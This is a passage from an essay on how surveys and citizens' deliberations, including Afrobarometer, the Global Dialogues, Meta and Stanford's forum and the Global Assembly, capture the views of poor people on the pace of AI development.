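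Gallup had partly answered this criticism in 1947, long before Bourdieu's lecture, when he proposed asking about each issue in five steps: what people know about it, what they think in their own words, whether they favour a specific proposal, why, and how strongly they feel. The first step identifies people who have no opinion, and the second lets them raise something the pollster hadn't considered. The large international surveys of AI rely mostly on the third step, so Bourdieu's criticism applies to them more than it would to a survey that used all five.

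Bourdieu's argument should make people cautious about headlines like "Nigerians back AI", but it would be a bad reason to stop polling the poor. Without those polls, ministers would hear only from lobbyists, which was Gallup's worry.

Even with good sampling, the sponsors' interests remain a problem, because a sponsor such as Google or the Future of Life Institute can influence the debate by leaving out a question. If no company or foundation wants to ask Mozambicans whether they would accept a slowdown, the rest of the world won't find out.

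Pollsters also claim to represent the public. In *Connected and Concerned*, Asunka, the head of Afrobarometer, and English, a colleague at a Canadian policy institute, write that African citizens' "voices, priorities and lived experiences must drive the agenda" on technology. They conclude that their findings show clearly where African citizens stand. But their main figures on online safety come from internet users in seven countries, which leaves out many of the poorest Africans. Afrobarometer also depends on foreign governments and foundations for funding, and it benefits when leaders treat its surveys as the voice of the people. It still compares well with most other claimants, because it interviews people in the language they choose and lets anyone analyse the data for free.

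### Citizens' forums

Bourdieu's first objection is much weaker if people can learn about an issue before they give their views. To make this possible, organisers of deliberative projects bring ordinary people together, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask what they think.

The Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, combine features of a survey and a forum. Participants answer set questions online, write replies in their own words and vote on one another's replies. A participant can introduce an idea the organisers hadn't thought of, and the votes show whether people in other countries agree. But participants don't spend days questioning experts, and anyone without an internet connection can't take part. Participants' answers about jobs and children don't show what pace of development they wanted. The project has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic,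 which gives it access to the companies and a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a fuller exercise in 2024 with people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In Stanford's method, participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. The participants were generally willing to let AI agents remember past conversations, as long as users could see and control what was stored. This finding is useful for designing products, but Meta chose a subject that mattered to Meta, and the participants had no chance to decide whether anyone should build more powerful agents.

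The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change shows how organisers could include poorer people. It chose locations around the world by a lottery that favoured densely populated areas. Local organisations then approached people near each location, and a second lottery picked 100 members from those who were willing. The organisers provided internet connections and interpreters, so that a farmer who had never been online could take part. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, set out options for a global citizens' deliberation on AI.

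An assembly that mirrored the world's population would still include few extremely poor people. About 440 million of the 811 million people in extreme poverty are aged 15 or over. They make up roughly 7% of everyone that age, so an assembly of 100 would have about seven of them. Those seven might hesitate to contradict a schoolteacher or a civil servant, and the other 93 could outvote them on any issue.

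Organisers could instead hold separate assemblies for extremely poor people in places such as Bihar, northern Nigeria and rural Mozambique. Members could spend the first day on what they most want to change in their lives, before anyone mentions AI. They could then hear the case for speeding up frontier development and the case for slowing it down, and give their views on pace before and after the discussion. Whoever writes the briefing will strongly influence people who have just heard of AI, so an advocate of acceleration and one of a slowdown should both have to approve it.
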